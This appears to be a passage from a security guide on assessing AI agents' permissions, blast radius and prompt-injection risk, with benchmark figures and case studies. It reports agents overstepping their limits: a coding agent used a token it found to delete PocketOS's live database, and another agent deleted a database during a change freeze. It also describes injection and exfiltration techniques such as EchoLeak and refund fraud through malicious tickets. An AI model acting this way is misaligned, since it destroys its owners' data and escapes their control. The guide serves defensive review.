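In both attacks, the attackers copied tokens from a supplier's servers, as they could have done with any connected product. Neither attack depended on AI, and the attackers didn't use prompt injection or otherwise mislead a model. The same thing happened in October 2025 with Gainsight, which supplies software for managing customer relationships. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that the attackers stole and reused tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts.

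AI tools seem to make the problem worse. An agent that works across email, files and calendars needs more scopes than a tool with one function, and employees can sign up for one without asking anyone. Two incidents are too few to show that AI suppliers lose tokens more often than others. Thieves also have a new motive, since a token for an AI service lets them run expensive models at the victim's expense. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers were stealing such tokens for this purpose. Rauch suspects that AI also helped the attacker at Vercel, but his evidence is weak, mainly the attacker's speed and knowledge of the company's systems.

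| Choice | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | A token that can add sales leads but can't export old tickets | Access to selected documents instead of "Allow All" |
| Shorter lifetime | Removing connections that nobody uses | Revoking all tokens in March, when Context.ai found the intruder |
| Safer storage | Keeping each customer's tokens under a separate key | Marking customers' passwords and keys as sensitive |
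| Restricted use | Accepting the token only from Drift's own servers | Letting staff connect only approved tools |

Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little at Cloudflare, where the export took three minutes and even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough. Removing a connection altogether works better. The security company Sophos (2025) reports that its subsidiary Secureworks shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Old keys can also be dangerous long after a leak. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers could still use a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that passes requests to language models, because nobody had revoked it.

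The best evidence for any single control comes from Okta, which sells login software and used Drift with Salesforce. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account, and the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. This is close to a natural experiment, because the same campaign succeeded at other companies that used Drift. However, Okta's account of its own success is hard to check from outside. The attackers might also have been able to get around the restriction by sending requests from an approved address, since they had been inside Drift's cloud environment.

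Okta also recommends binding each token to the software that requested it, for example with an OAuth extension called DPoP. The software then has to prove that it holds a secret key, and a copied token is useless without that key. This only helps if the supplier keeps the key where a thief can't copy it too. Both measures only work if the service that holds the data supports them, and Okta complains that many services don't even offer address restrictions.

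### Why many customers lose at once

A shared supplier creates the same kind of risk across many companies as the service account does within one. Suppose 700 companies each have a 2% chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, about 14 companies are breached each year, and the number rarely falls outside 7 to 21. If all 700 instead depend on one supplier with a 2% chance of a breach, nothing happens in 98 years out of 100 and all 700 are exposed together in the other two. The average is still 14 a year, but the losses are what economists and insurers call *correlated*.

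For a single customer, the chance of a breach is 2% either way, but a breach that hits many customers at once can be harder to deal with. Forensics firms get hundreds of calls in the same week, and a company's other suppliers may also be affected. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Cloudflare and Zscaler, both security companies, lost support tickets or contact details through Drift, so buying from both would not have spread this risk. Stolen tickets can also contain keys to other companies' systems, so one theft can lead to another.

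The supplier doesn't pay for most of the damage. Cloudflare had to search its stolen tickets, replace the 104 tokens, warn its customers, and disconnect and reconnect every outside tool linked to Salesforce. Nobody has published a total for all victims, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a breach costs each of the 700 customers 50,000 euros, or 35 million in total, and costs the supplier 2 million. For 100,000 euros a year, the supplier could store tokens more safely and cut the chance of a breach from 2% to 1%. The change would save the supplier an expected 20,000 euros a year and its customers 350,000. The combined saving is well above the price, but a supplier that counts only its own losses won't make the change.

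Customers could solve this by paying more for safer storage, which would cost each of them about 143 euros a year and save each an expected 500. But they usually can't see how a supplier stores tokens, so a careful supplier that raises its prices may lose business to a careless one.

This argument has limits, because a supplier can lose a lot of business after a breach. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September 2025, and Cloudflare removed all of Salesloft's software. In the example, the supplier would have enough reason to pay for safer storage if a breach cost it more than 10 million euros. Clari/Salesloft also says Clari hired an outside firm to test its login controls in response to recent token thefts elsewhere. Suppliers do respond to risk, but they may still spend less on security than their customers would want. A contract can narrow the gap by making the supplier pay part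 of its customers' costs, though this couldn't have helped Vercel, which had no contract with Context.ai.

### What to ask a supplier

General assurances are of limited use here. Salesloft's *Trust Center* lists yearly outside audits and penetration tests, which are good practice but don't tell a customer where its tokens are. Okta sets specific requirements for its suppliers, including a central login for all staff, automatic removal of old accounts, limits on where tokens work, and detailed logs. Together with the two incidents, they suggest these questions:

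- Which scopes does the product need, and which features stop working if we refuse the rest?
- Where do you store our tokens, and could one stolen key open every customer's?
- Can we limit our tokens to your published internet addresses, or bind them to your software?
- Can we revoke them ourselves? Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to cancel each key at the service that issued it.
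- How soon after a suspected breach will you tell us, and can we get logs of what your software did with our data?
- Which other companies can reach our data through you? Salesloft announced three new ones between February and May 2026.
- How much of our cost would you cover after a breach?

A small customer can't force a large supplier to change its product, and it usually can't verify what the supplier tells it. It can still choose the narrowest scopes available or leave out a connection, as Sophos did. If a supplier can't say where it keeps tokens, that is a good reason to give it access only to data the customer could tolerate losing.

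### Reviewing the access already granted

Most companies have approved more tools than they remember. Trend Micro recommends treating each approved application as a supplier, even if the company has never paid for it. The following review adapts Trend Micro's steps for Google Workspace. Other systems have similar lists of approved applications.

1. Export the list of connected applications from the administrator's console, under the settings for third-party access. Do the same in the customer database, the ticketing system and the code store, because each issues its own tokens. API keys may not appear on these lists, so look for them separately.
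2. For each application, write down who approved it, what it does, which scopes it has and when it last used them. Start with those that can read all email or files, or change records.
3. Revoke access for any application that has no owner or that nobody has used for 90 days. Do this in the system that issued the token, because deleting an account with the supplier may leave the token working.
4. Replace broad permissions with narrower ones where the supplier allows it. This usually means disconnecting the tool and approving it again.
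5. Check where the remaining tokens connect from. A recent date of last use isn't reassuring if the user was a thief. Google keeps these logs for only six months on many subscriptions, so a company that reviews once a year will miss part of the record.
6. Require an administrator's approval for new applications that ask for broad scopes.

Suppose the company with the support assistant finds 40 connected applications. Staff haven't used 15 of them for 90 days, and another 5 belong to people who have left. Revoking these 20 would disrupt almost no work. One of the remaining applications is the tool that summarises complaints. Its token can open all 200,000 customer records and issue refunds, because the manager accepted every scope it requested. Replacing that token with one that can only read last month's tickets cuts the tool's expected exposure from 4,000 records a year to 400, and prevents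 anyone who steals the new token from issuing refunds.

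## Establishing what the system can decide and do

Nobody meant the complaint-summary tool to issue refunds, but its token allowed it to. The support assistant may have similar unintended powers, which a description of its job won't reveal. The review therefore needs a second inventory of what the system can decide and do.

### The action inventory

The reviewer lists every tool the agent can call. Beside each one he notes what its credential permits, who can influence the text the agent acts on, whether the company can reverse the action, and who relies on the result. For the support assistant, the list might look like this:

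| Tool | What the credential permits | Who can influence the input | Can the company undo it? | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record search | Reading all 200,000 customer records | Anyone who sends a ticket | No, once the data has left | The assistant, when it decides on a refund |
| Replies | Emailing any address | Anyone who sends a ticket or edits a help article | No | Customers, who may take a reply as a promise |
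| Refunds | Paying up to 200 euros, 500 times a day | Anyone who sends a ticket or edits the refund policy | Rarely, once the money has arrived | Accounts staff, who book refunds without checking them |
| Case notes | Writing to the memory of any open case | Anyone who sends a ticket | Yes, if somebody notices | The assistant, in later sessions |

As with the data inventory, the permissions should come from testing the credential, because a tool called "reply to customer" may accept any email address. The last column shows how far an error can spread. If accounts staff book every refund without checking it, nobody after the assistant will catch a false one.

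OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, adds a useful concept, the *maximum completed effect*, which is how much an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. For example, an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to send can't send a message on its own. But it has already read the cases, and the person who checks the message can't prevent a leak by another route.

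An agent can also act within its limits but outside its job. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. The inventory should therefore state each tool's purpose as well as what it allows.

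Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, provide a checklist for finding actions the reviewer has missed. They list eight ways an agent can harm the organisation that runs it:

- leaking credentials
- exposing infrastructure
- exposing personal data
- revealing confidential business relationships
- destroying data or other assets
- smuggling data out through permitted tools
- coming under an attacker's lasting control
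- acting without the required approval

Whether an action belongs on this list depends on the owner. For example, forwarding an email to an outside address is routine if the owner trusts the recipient but otherwise a leak, and a filter can't distinguish the two cases from the email alone. The reviewer should therefore write down who may receive what information.

### Giving the attacker the tools

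In David C's test, the reviewer works out the worst case from the inventory by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the tools. The reviewer considers what the attacker could do with each tool, counting the limits that ordinary software enforces but ignoring the system prompt and anything else that depends on the model's good behaviour.

Through the support assistant, the stranger could email himself all 200,000 customer records. He could also issue refunds up to the limit of 100,000 euros a day, so the company could lose up to 300,000 euros if it took three days to discover the fraud. If the payment system rejected any refund that would take the day's total above 5,000 euros, the loss over those three days would be at most 15,000 euros. The cap has to be in the payment system because a limit written in the prompt would not constrain a stranger with direct access to the refund tool.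 It also has to be high enough to cover refunds on an ordinary busy day, and it does not protect the customer records.

Models often ignore malicious instructions, and the test doesn't account for this, so it may seem too pessimistic. A reviewer should estimate separately how often attacks succeed, because a model that refuses nine attempts out of ten can do just as much harm on the tenth. A more serious weakness is that the test covers only the tools on the list, and an agent may find others.

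David C also recommends a design rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer may see only her own orders and ask only for her own refund, so the assistant should have the same limits while it handles her ticket. This would cut the worst case for a single ticket from 200,000 records to one.

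### How an attacker confuses a deputy

The guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrates the confused deputy with a purchasing department. An organisation has an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output.

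An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The tool can't approve payments, but the agent can, and it acts on requests that arrive through the tool. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments that he couldn't have approved himself.

The finance system accepts the payment because the agent's credentials are genuine and its permissions cover it. The log looks legitimate because it correctly records that the purchasing agent approved the payment, but it doesn't show who caused the agent to do so. OpenAI recommends records that connect each action to the task and to the person who started it. Even these may point to an innocent employee if the instruction was in a document that the agent opened on her behalf, so an investigator also needs to know what the agent had read.

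The attacker may also be an insider. In another scenario in the Five Eyes guide, an employee outside the IT team asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs even though the employee's don't.

Ordinary software can often avoid this problem by passing on the requester's identity, so that the next system can check what that person may do. Language models make this harder because they mix everyone's text together, and David C calls them "inherently confusable". *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes the problem as a mismatch between trust and permission. An agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with whatever it reads. An agent that may read email can use that same permission to summarise meeting notes or to look for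 password-reset links.

Shi and colleagues also argue that no checking program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. They imagine an agent that simulates a computer program and attempts a forbidden deletion only if the program eventually stops. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program stops, but this is the halting problem, which has no general solution. The result concerns what arbitrary agents might attempt, so a company can still establish that an agent with no access to payments can't issue refunds. The proof is a good reason to base the review on permissions instead of predictions about behaviour.

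### Dangerous combinations

Tools that are acceptable alone can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that leads the agent to collect the private data and send it out.

The outgoing channel is the hardest part to recognise. Email is obvious, but Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw since 2023. The makers promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the outgoing channel. But a company that connects tools from several makers can recreate the combination, and no single maker can then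 fix it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does. Property C is broader than Willison's outgoing channel because it also covers changes the agent makes. This matters for the support assistant, since a fraudulent refund costs money even if no data leaves the company.

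The assistant has all three properties. Removing A would mean accepting tickets only from trusted senders, which makes no sense for customer support. Without B, it could answer general questions from the help articles but couldn't look up an order. Without C, it could read the ticket and the customer's record and draft a reply or a refund for an employee to approve. Removing C keeps most of the usefulness but takes up employees' time. The company could also split the work, with the assistant answering general questions on its own and employees handling anything that involves an account.

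The rule is a quick way to find designs that need more work, but passing it is fairly weak evidence that a design is safe. Meta doesn't claim that an agent with only two of the properties is safe. An agent with only A and B can still give its user false information, and an employee may approve a bad refund without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions.

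A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much can be at risk when an agent has all three. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot, an assistant for office workers, can by design read email, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider send an email that made Copilot disclose such information to the sender. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

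Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and a fix was in place by June (Willison, 2025). Microsoft classed the flaw as critical but told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), rates the technical impact as "total" and lists no exploitation. There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data, so it is evidence only of what an attacker could have taken.

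The researchers, quoted by TechRepublic, objected that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data. This is the same idea as David C's rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. Microsoft closed the route that Aim had found, but Copilot still needs to read both outside email and internal files to be useful. Another such flaw, SearchLeak, appeared in June 2026 and let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through specially made links, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft has patched that one too.

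### Measuring the blast radius

With more than a few tools, it helps to draw the permissions as a graph. Each component, data store and action is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another if control of the first lets an attacker read, change or trigger the second. The blast radius of a component is everything he can reach from it by following the arrows. To put a number on it, the reviewer adds up the value of every point reached, counting each once:

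blast radius(*c*) = sum of value(*v*) over all points *v* reachable from *c*

In the purchasing scenario, one arrow runs from the minor tool to the purchasing agent, because the agent acts on the tool's requests. Others run from the agent to payments and contracts. Arrows should also run to every agent that relies on the purchasing agent's output, and people tend to forget these.

The graph shows whether an attacker can reach something but not how much of it he can use. The refund tool is one arrow away whether the limit is 5,000 euros or 100,000. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, deals with this by adding a budget. He considers chains in which a person gives a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second, and so on. Each agent has a set of permitted resources and a ceiling on the total harm it may risk. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1, and using it takes up part of the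 budget. The maximum blast radius of agent *i* is then

BR(*i*) = all resources *r* permitted to *i* with score(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*i*) − used(*i*)

By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the harm is to reverse, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. Muruaga rates a customer record 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 on these factors, for a score of 0.72. His other examples include sending an external email (0.78), a shared team document (0.40) and a calendar entry (0.14).

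Suppose the support company divides its assistant into three agents. A coordinator reads tickets and writes to customers. It passes returns to a returns agent, which asks a scheduling agent to book collections. The company sets the coordinator's ceiling at 2.00, and each later agent's ceiling is 70% of the one before it, which is Muruaga's default. The coordinator has already opened one customer record, so 0.72 of the budget has been used for all three agents.

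| Agent | Permitted resources | Ceiling | Budget left | Can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Customer records, outside email, returns policy, calendar | 2.00 | 1.28 | All four |
| Returns agent | Customer records, returns policy, calendar | 1.40 | 0.68 | Returns policy, calendar |
| Scheduling agent | Returns policy, calendar | 0.98 | 0.26 | Calendar |

The returns agent has permission to open customer records, but opening one uses 0.72 and only 0.68 is left under the ceiling. If the agent needs the record to do its job, the company has to raise the ceiling or have the coordinator pass on the order details.

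Muruaga proves that the blast radius never grows along such a chain, though it may not shrink. Permissions can only shrink from one agent to the next, ceilings can only fall, and each agent inherits the budget already used, so an earlier agent could reach anything a later one can. Without that inheritance, the blast radius could grow. If the coordinator had used 1.90 of its 2.00 and the returns agent started from zero, the returns agent could reach things the coordinator no longer could.

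The proof assumes that software outside the models sets the permissions, keeps the budget and applies the same scores to every agent. In practice, every tool call also has to go through that software, and the attacker must be unable to compromise it. A company whose agents share one powerful service account doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to its system.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem limits an agent's authority but not its influence. An attacker who controls the scheduling agent can directly change only the calendar. But the attacker can also send a misleading message to the returns agent, which may repeat it to the coordinator, and the coordinator can read records and send email. The permission graph has arrows running back up the chain, so the attacker can indirectly reach all four resources. Measuring both authority and influence is useful because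 a large difference between them shows where one agent trusts another too much.

Muruaga's system reduces this risk by banning certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. It can't detect harm in a single action that the agent is allowed to take, such as issuing a fraudulent refund. In one set of tests, about 60% of the attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded for this reason. The tests were synthetic and used no data from a working business. For a budget decision, the list of reachable resources is more useful than the scores, which depend on judgement. The reviewer can add the company's own record counts and euro amounts to the list.

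### Decisions as well as actions

A list of a system's tools doesn't cover the harm it can do through its answers alone. David C's recruitment system only produces scores, but a hidden line in a CV can corrupt the decision about one candidate, and altered scoring instructions would corrupt the decisions about every candidate.

According to its logs, the support assistant averages 1,000 conversations a day. Suppose someone changes the refund period in its instructions from 30 days to 14, and 4% of conversations are refund requests for purchases between 14 and 30 days old. The assistant then wrongly refuses 40 customers a day, giving each a polite and consistent answer. If nobody notices for a month, it wrongly refuses 1,200. A payment limit would not help, because the assistant isn't paying anyone. A note planted in memory can have the same effect if the system shares its memory between customers.

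Wrong answers can bind the company too. Zhang and Jiang cite Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a customer unauthorised refund terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

The inventory should therefore have a row for each kind of decision, such as who is eligible for a refund, which tickets are urgent and when to involve a person. For each one, the reviewer notes where the rule is stored, who can change it, how many cases a day it affects and who would notice if it were wrong. Customers usually complain when they lose money but not when they receive too much, so the company has to look for overpayments itself.

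### Damage without an attacker

The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker. It happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, not in May, as IT Brew reported. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. After encountering the mismatched credentials in a test environment, it searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, as Gizmochina reports. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

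TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent later produced a written confession, which got much of the attention. A model's explanation of its own mistake is more generated text, so it isn't good evidence of the cause. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on the systems around the model. Besides the missing confirmation step, he pointed out that the token worked outside the test environment and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Crane has a reason to blame his suppliers, but these are specific claims about how the systems worked, and a review could have found each problem he describes.

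It isn't clear how much data PocketOS lost permanently. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, but also that a full reconstruction would take weeks.

Meta's rule wouldn't have caught this agent. It could access a sensitive system and change it, but as far as anyone has reported, it wasn't reading untrusted text, so it had only two of the three properties. David C's test would also have missed the problem if the reviewer had listed only the tools PocketOS meant the agent to have. The list also needs to include any credential the agent could find, for example by searching the files it can read.

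In another 2026 case, a coding agent deleted both the backups and two and a half years of data belonging to the online course platform DataTalks.Club while moving it to a new server, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). A reviewer who relies on backups to answer "yes" to "Can the company undo it?" should first check that the agent can't delete them.

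Telling an agent not to change something doesn't remove its ability to do so. Fortune (2025) reports, based on the user's posts, that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests.

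### Upgrading the model

Companies often replace an agent's model with a newer one without changing anything else. A review of permissions alone would show no change, but the agent may now be able to do more with the same permissions. The Five Eyes guide warns that agents can combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and recommends retesting agents when the model changes.

In the PocketOS case, a less capable agent might have stopped at the mismatched credentials and reported an error. The agent involved could search the code, recognise a token and work out how to use it. The path to the database already existed, but it was only dangerous with an agent that could find it. A better model effectively adds arrows that the reviewer had left out of the permission graph because they seemed too unlikely.

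The same applies when an attacker is steering the agent. A weak model misled by a malicious ticket might reveal the one record it has open. A stronger model could follow the attacker's instructions through hundreds of steps, choosing customers whose orders make a refund believable and keeping each refund small enough to avoid attention. The daily limit would still be 100,000 euros, but the fraud would be more likely to reach it and to last for several days.

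Better models may also be harder to mislead and make fewer careless mistakes, so an upgrade doesn't always increase the expected loss. But a company can't assume that the two effects cancel out. Before an upgrade, it should recheck the inventory and test the new model in a copy of the system with fake records and payments, looking for anything the model can reach that isn't in the inventory. For the support assistant, one test is to leave an unused token in an old ticket and see whether the new model finds and uses it.

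## Allowing for outputs that vary and can be manipulated

Suppose the company tests the support assistant's new model, and the model leaves the unused access token alone. The assistant's output is probabilistic, so it might use the token on another run with the same ticket. One test shows only one possible behavior. Repeating the test gives an estimate of how often the assistant misbehaves, and the company must then decide what rate it can tolerate.

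### Why the same request can lead to different actions

The assistant chooses its words partly at random, so a difference of one word early on can lead it to use a different tool several steps later. Many providers let customers reduce this randomness. That makes the assistant easier to test but not safer, because a malicious ticket that works once will then tend to work every time.

The rest of the input also changes. The assistant may find a help article that someone edited yesterday, or a note from an earlier session. Sometimes a different model answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that some requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a filter flags them as risky. This happened in 23% of the runs in one security test. The switch made no noticeable difference to the results of that test, but a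 company that has tested one model may be relying on another part of the time.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that developers shouldn't expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, the *parameterised query*. With this fix, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the user's input, such as a name, separately. The database treats that input as a value to look up, even if it reads like a command.

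A language model receives instructions and tickets as one run of text, with no built-in separation between them. A developer can put labels around a ticket to mark it as data, and can train the model to follow those labels. The labels are also text, though, and the model will probably follow them but isn't guaranteed to.

David C still recommends such labels because they make attacks harder. He is more wary of filters that search for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests a language model may be the wrong tool.

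Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Better defaults eventually made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their software, and this time there may be no fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

This is a strong argument against relying on a model to enforce a security rule, but it isn't evidence of how often attacks succeed. Spam filters offer no guarantee either, and most people still find them useful.

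### What the 2026 measurements show

Models have become much harder to hijack. The best public comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with model developers and British and American government institutes to build a benchmark from about 1,800 attacks that had worked on several models. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as data theft or unintended payments.

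Anthropic reports that 0.1% of single attempts to attack Fable 5.1 succeeded. The next table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. It includes figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used a slightly different set of attacks.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Published by | Safeguards in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic | None specific to prompt injection |
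| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic | None specific to prompt injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI | Switched on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI | Unclear |

OpenAI's own tests also show a large improvement. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts to hijack GPT-5.6 Sol through third-party text, and 0.21% of attempts against Astra. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

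A fixed list of attacks goes out of date. In July 2026, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 over 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added newer attacks and the rate was 4.8%, although a change in how the test handled risky requests may explain part of the rise.

Tests with *adaptive* attackers, who change their approach when it fails, are more demanding. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 13 scenarios. Extra software that inspects what the agent reads reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many tries. But the automated attacker had learned its attacks on earlier models, so attacks tuned to Opus 5 might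 succeed more often. Anthropic's point is also less reassuring for the support assistant, because anyone can send it repeated tickets and read the replies.

Attack success also depends on the setting. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The support assistant is closest to the last case, but it has its own instructions, documents and permissions, so that result may not apply to it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same caution about OpenAI's percentages, which measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working business.

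### What happens when the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) shows how misleading fixed tests can be. The study tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The defences relied on carefully worded instructions, training against known attacks, separate detectors, or checks that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

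For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to break it. They used four kinds of attack, three of them automated. One used the model's internal calculations, one used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and one searched through many variations. The fourth relied on more than 500 people in an online competition. Attacks on most of the defences had originally had success rates near zero, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

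These percentages don't predict how often criminals succeed, because the researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested each defence mostly on its own. They also found detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the study is convincing evidence that a near-zero score against known attacks is a poor predictor of how a defence will fare against a determined attacker.

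Developers have since changed how they train and test models. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps looking for new weaknesses, rather than against a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues had noted that only this kind of training had worked in image recognition. Anthropic cites their study as a reason for its adaptive tests.

Adaptive attackers still have an advantage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a new training method that cut the success rate of ready-made attacks to below 0.5%. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on as many as 4 of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen for their known weaknesses. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that revises its attacks after each response. It succeeded 79.2% of the time on a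 public test bed, compared with 41.5% for handcrafted attacks.

Detectors can also block legitimate work. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a detector blocked slightly more attacks than the new training method did, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16% of the time because the detector discarded whole documents that the agent needed. If a support assistant used such a detector, employees would need to answer the tickets it rejected, including some from customers who did nothing wrong.

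### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 1,000, this comes to 63%. The support assistant handles 1,000 conversations every day, so an attacker who sends ten tickets a day makes 1,000 attempts in just over three months while accounting for only 1% of the traffic.

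Nobody has good figures for how many attempts a typical company faces. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security found malicious instructions in 22% of the Model Context Protocol servers it had flagged as suspicious. This confirms that people plant such instructions in software that agents use, but it doesn't show how often a particular agent will read them.

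In practice, attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It often overstates it. In Anthropic's coding test, a success rate of 0.56% per attempt would give an attacker a 67% chance of succeeding in each scenario over 200 independent attempts. That would mean success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 13. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a similar example for an older model. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, which implies a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%.

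The average success rate of attacks may be too reassuring, because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others are fairly easy to break, and a company doesn't know beforehand which kind its own system resembles. In the 13 scenarios where Anthropic's attacker succeeded at all, it succeeded in about 1.7% of its attempts, three times the overall average.

The formula understates the risk when an attacker learns from failed attempts, as Liang and colleagues' program does. An attacker can also reuse wording that works. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Because these attempts all use the same text, most of them may succeed or fail together.

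### How much a clean test result proves

A company can use the same formula to interpret tests in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. The last column below shows what the highest plausible rate would mean over 1,000 independent attempts.

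| Tests with no failure | Highest plausible rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

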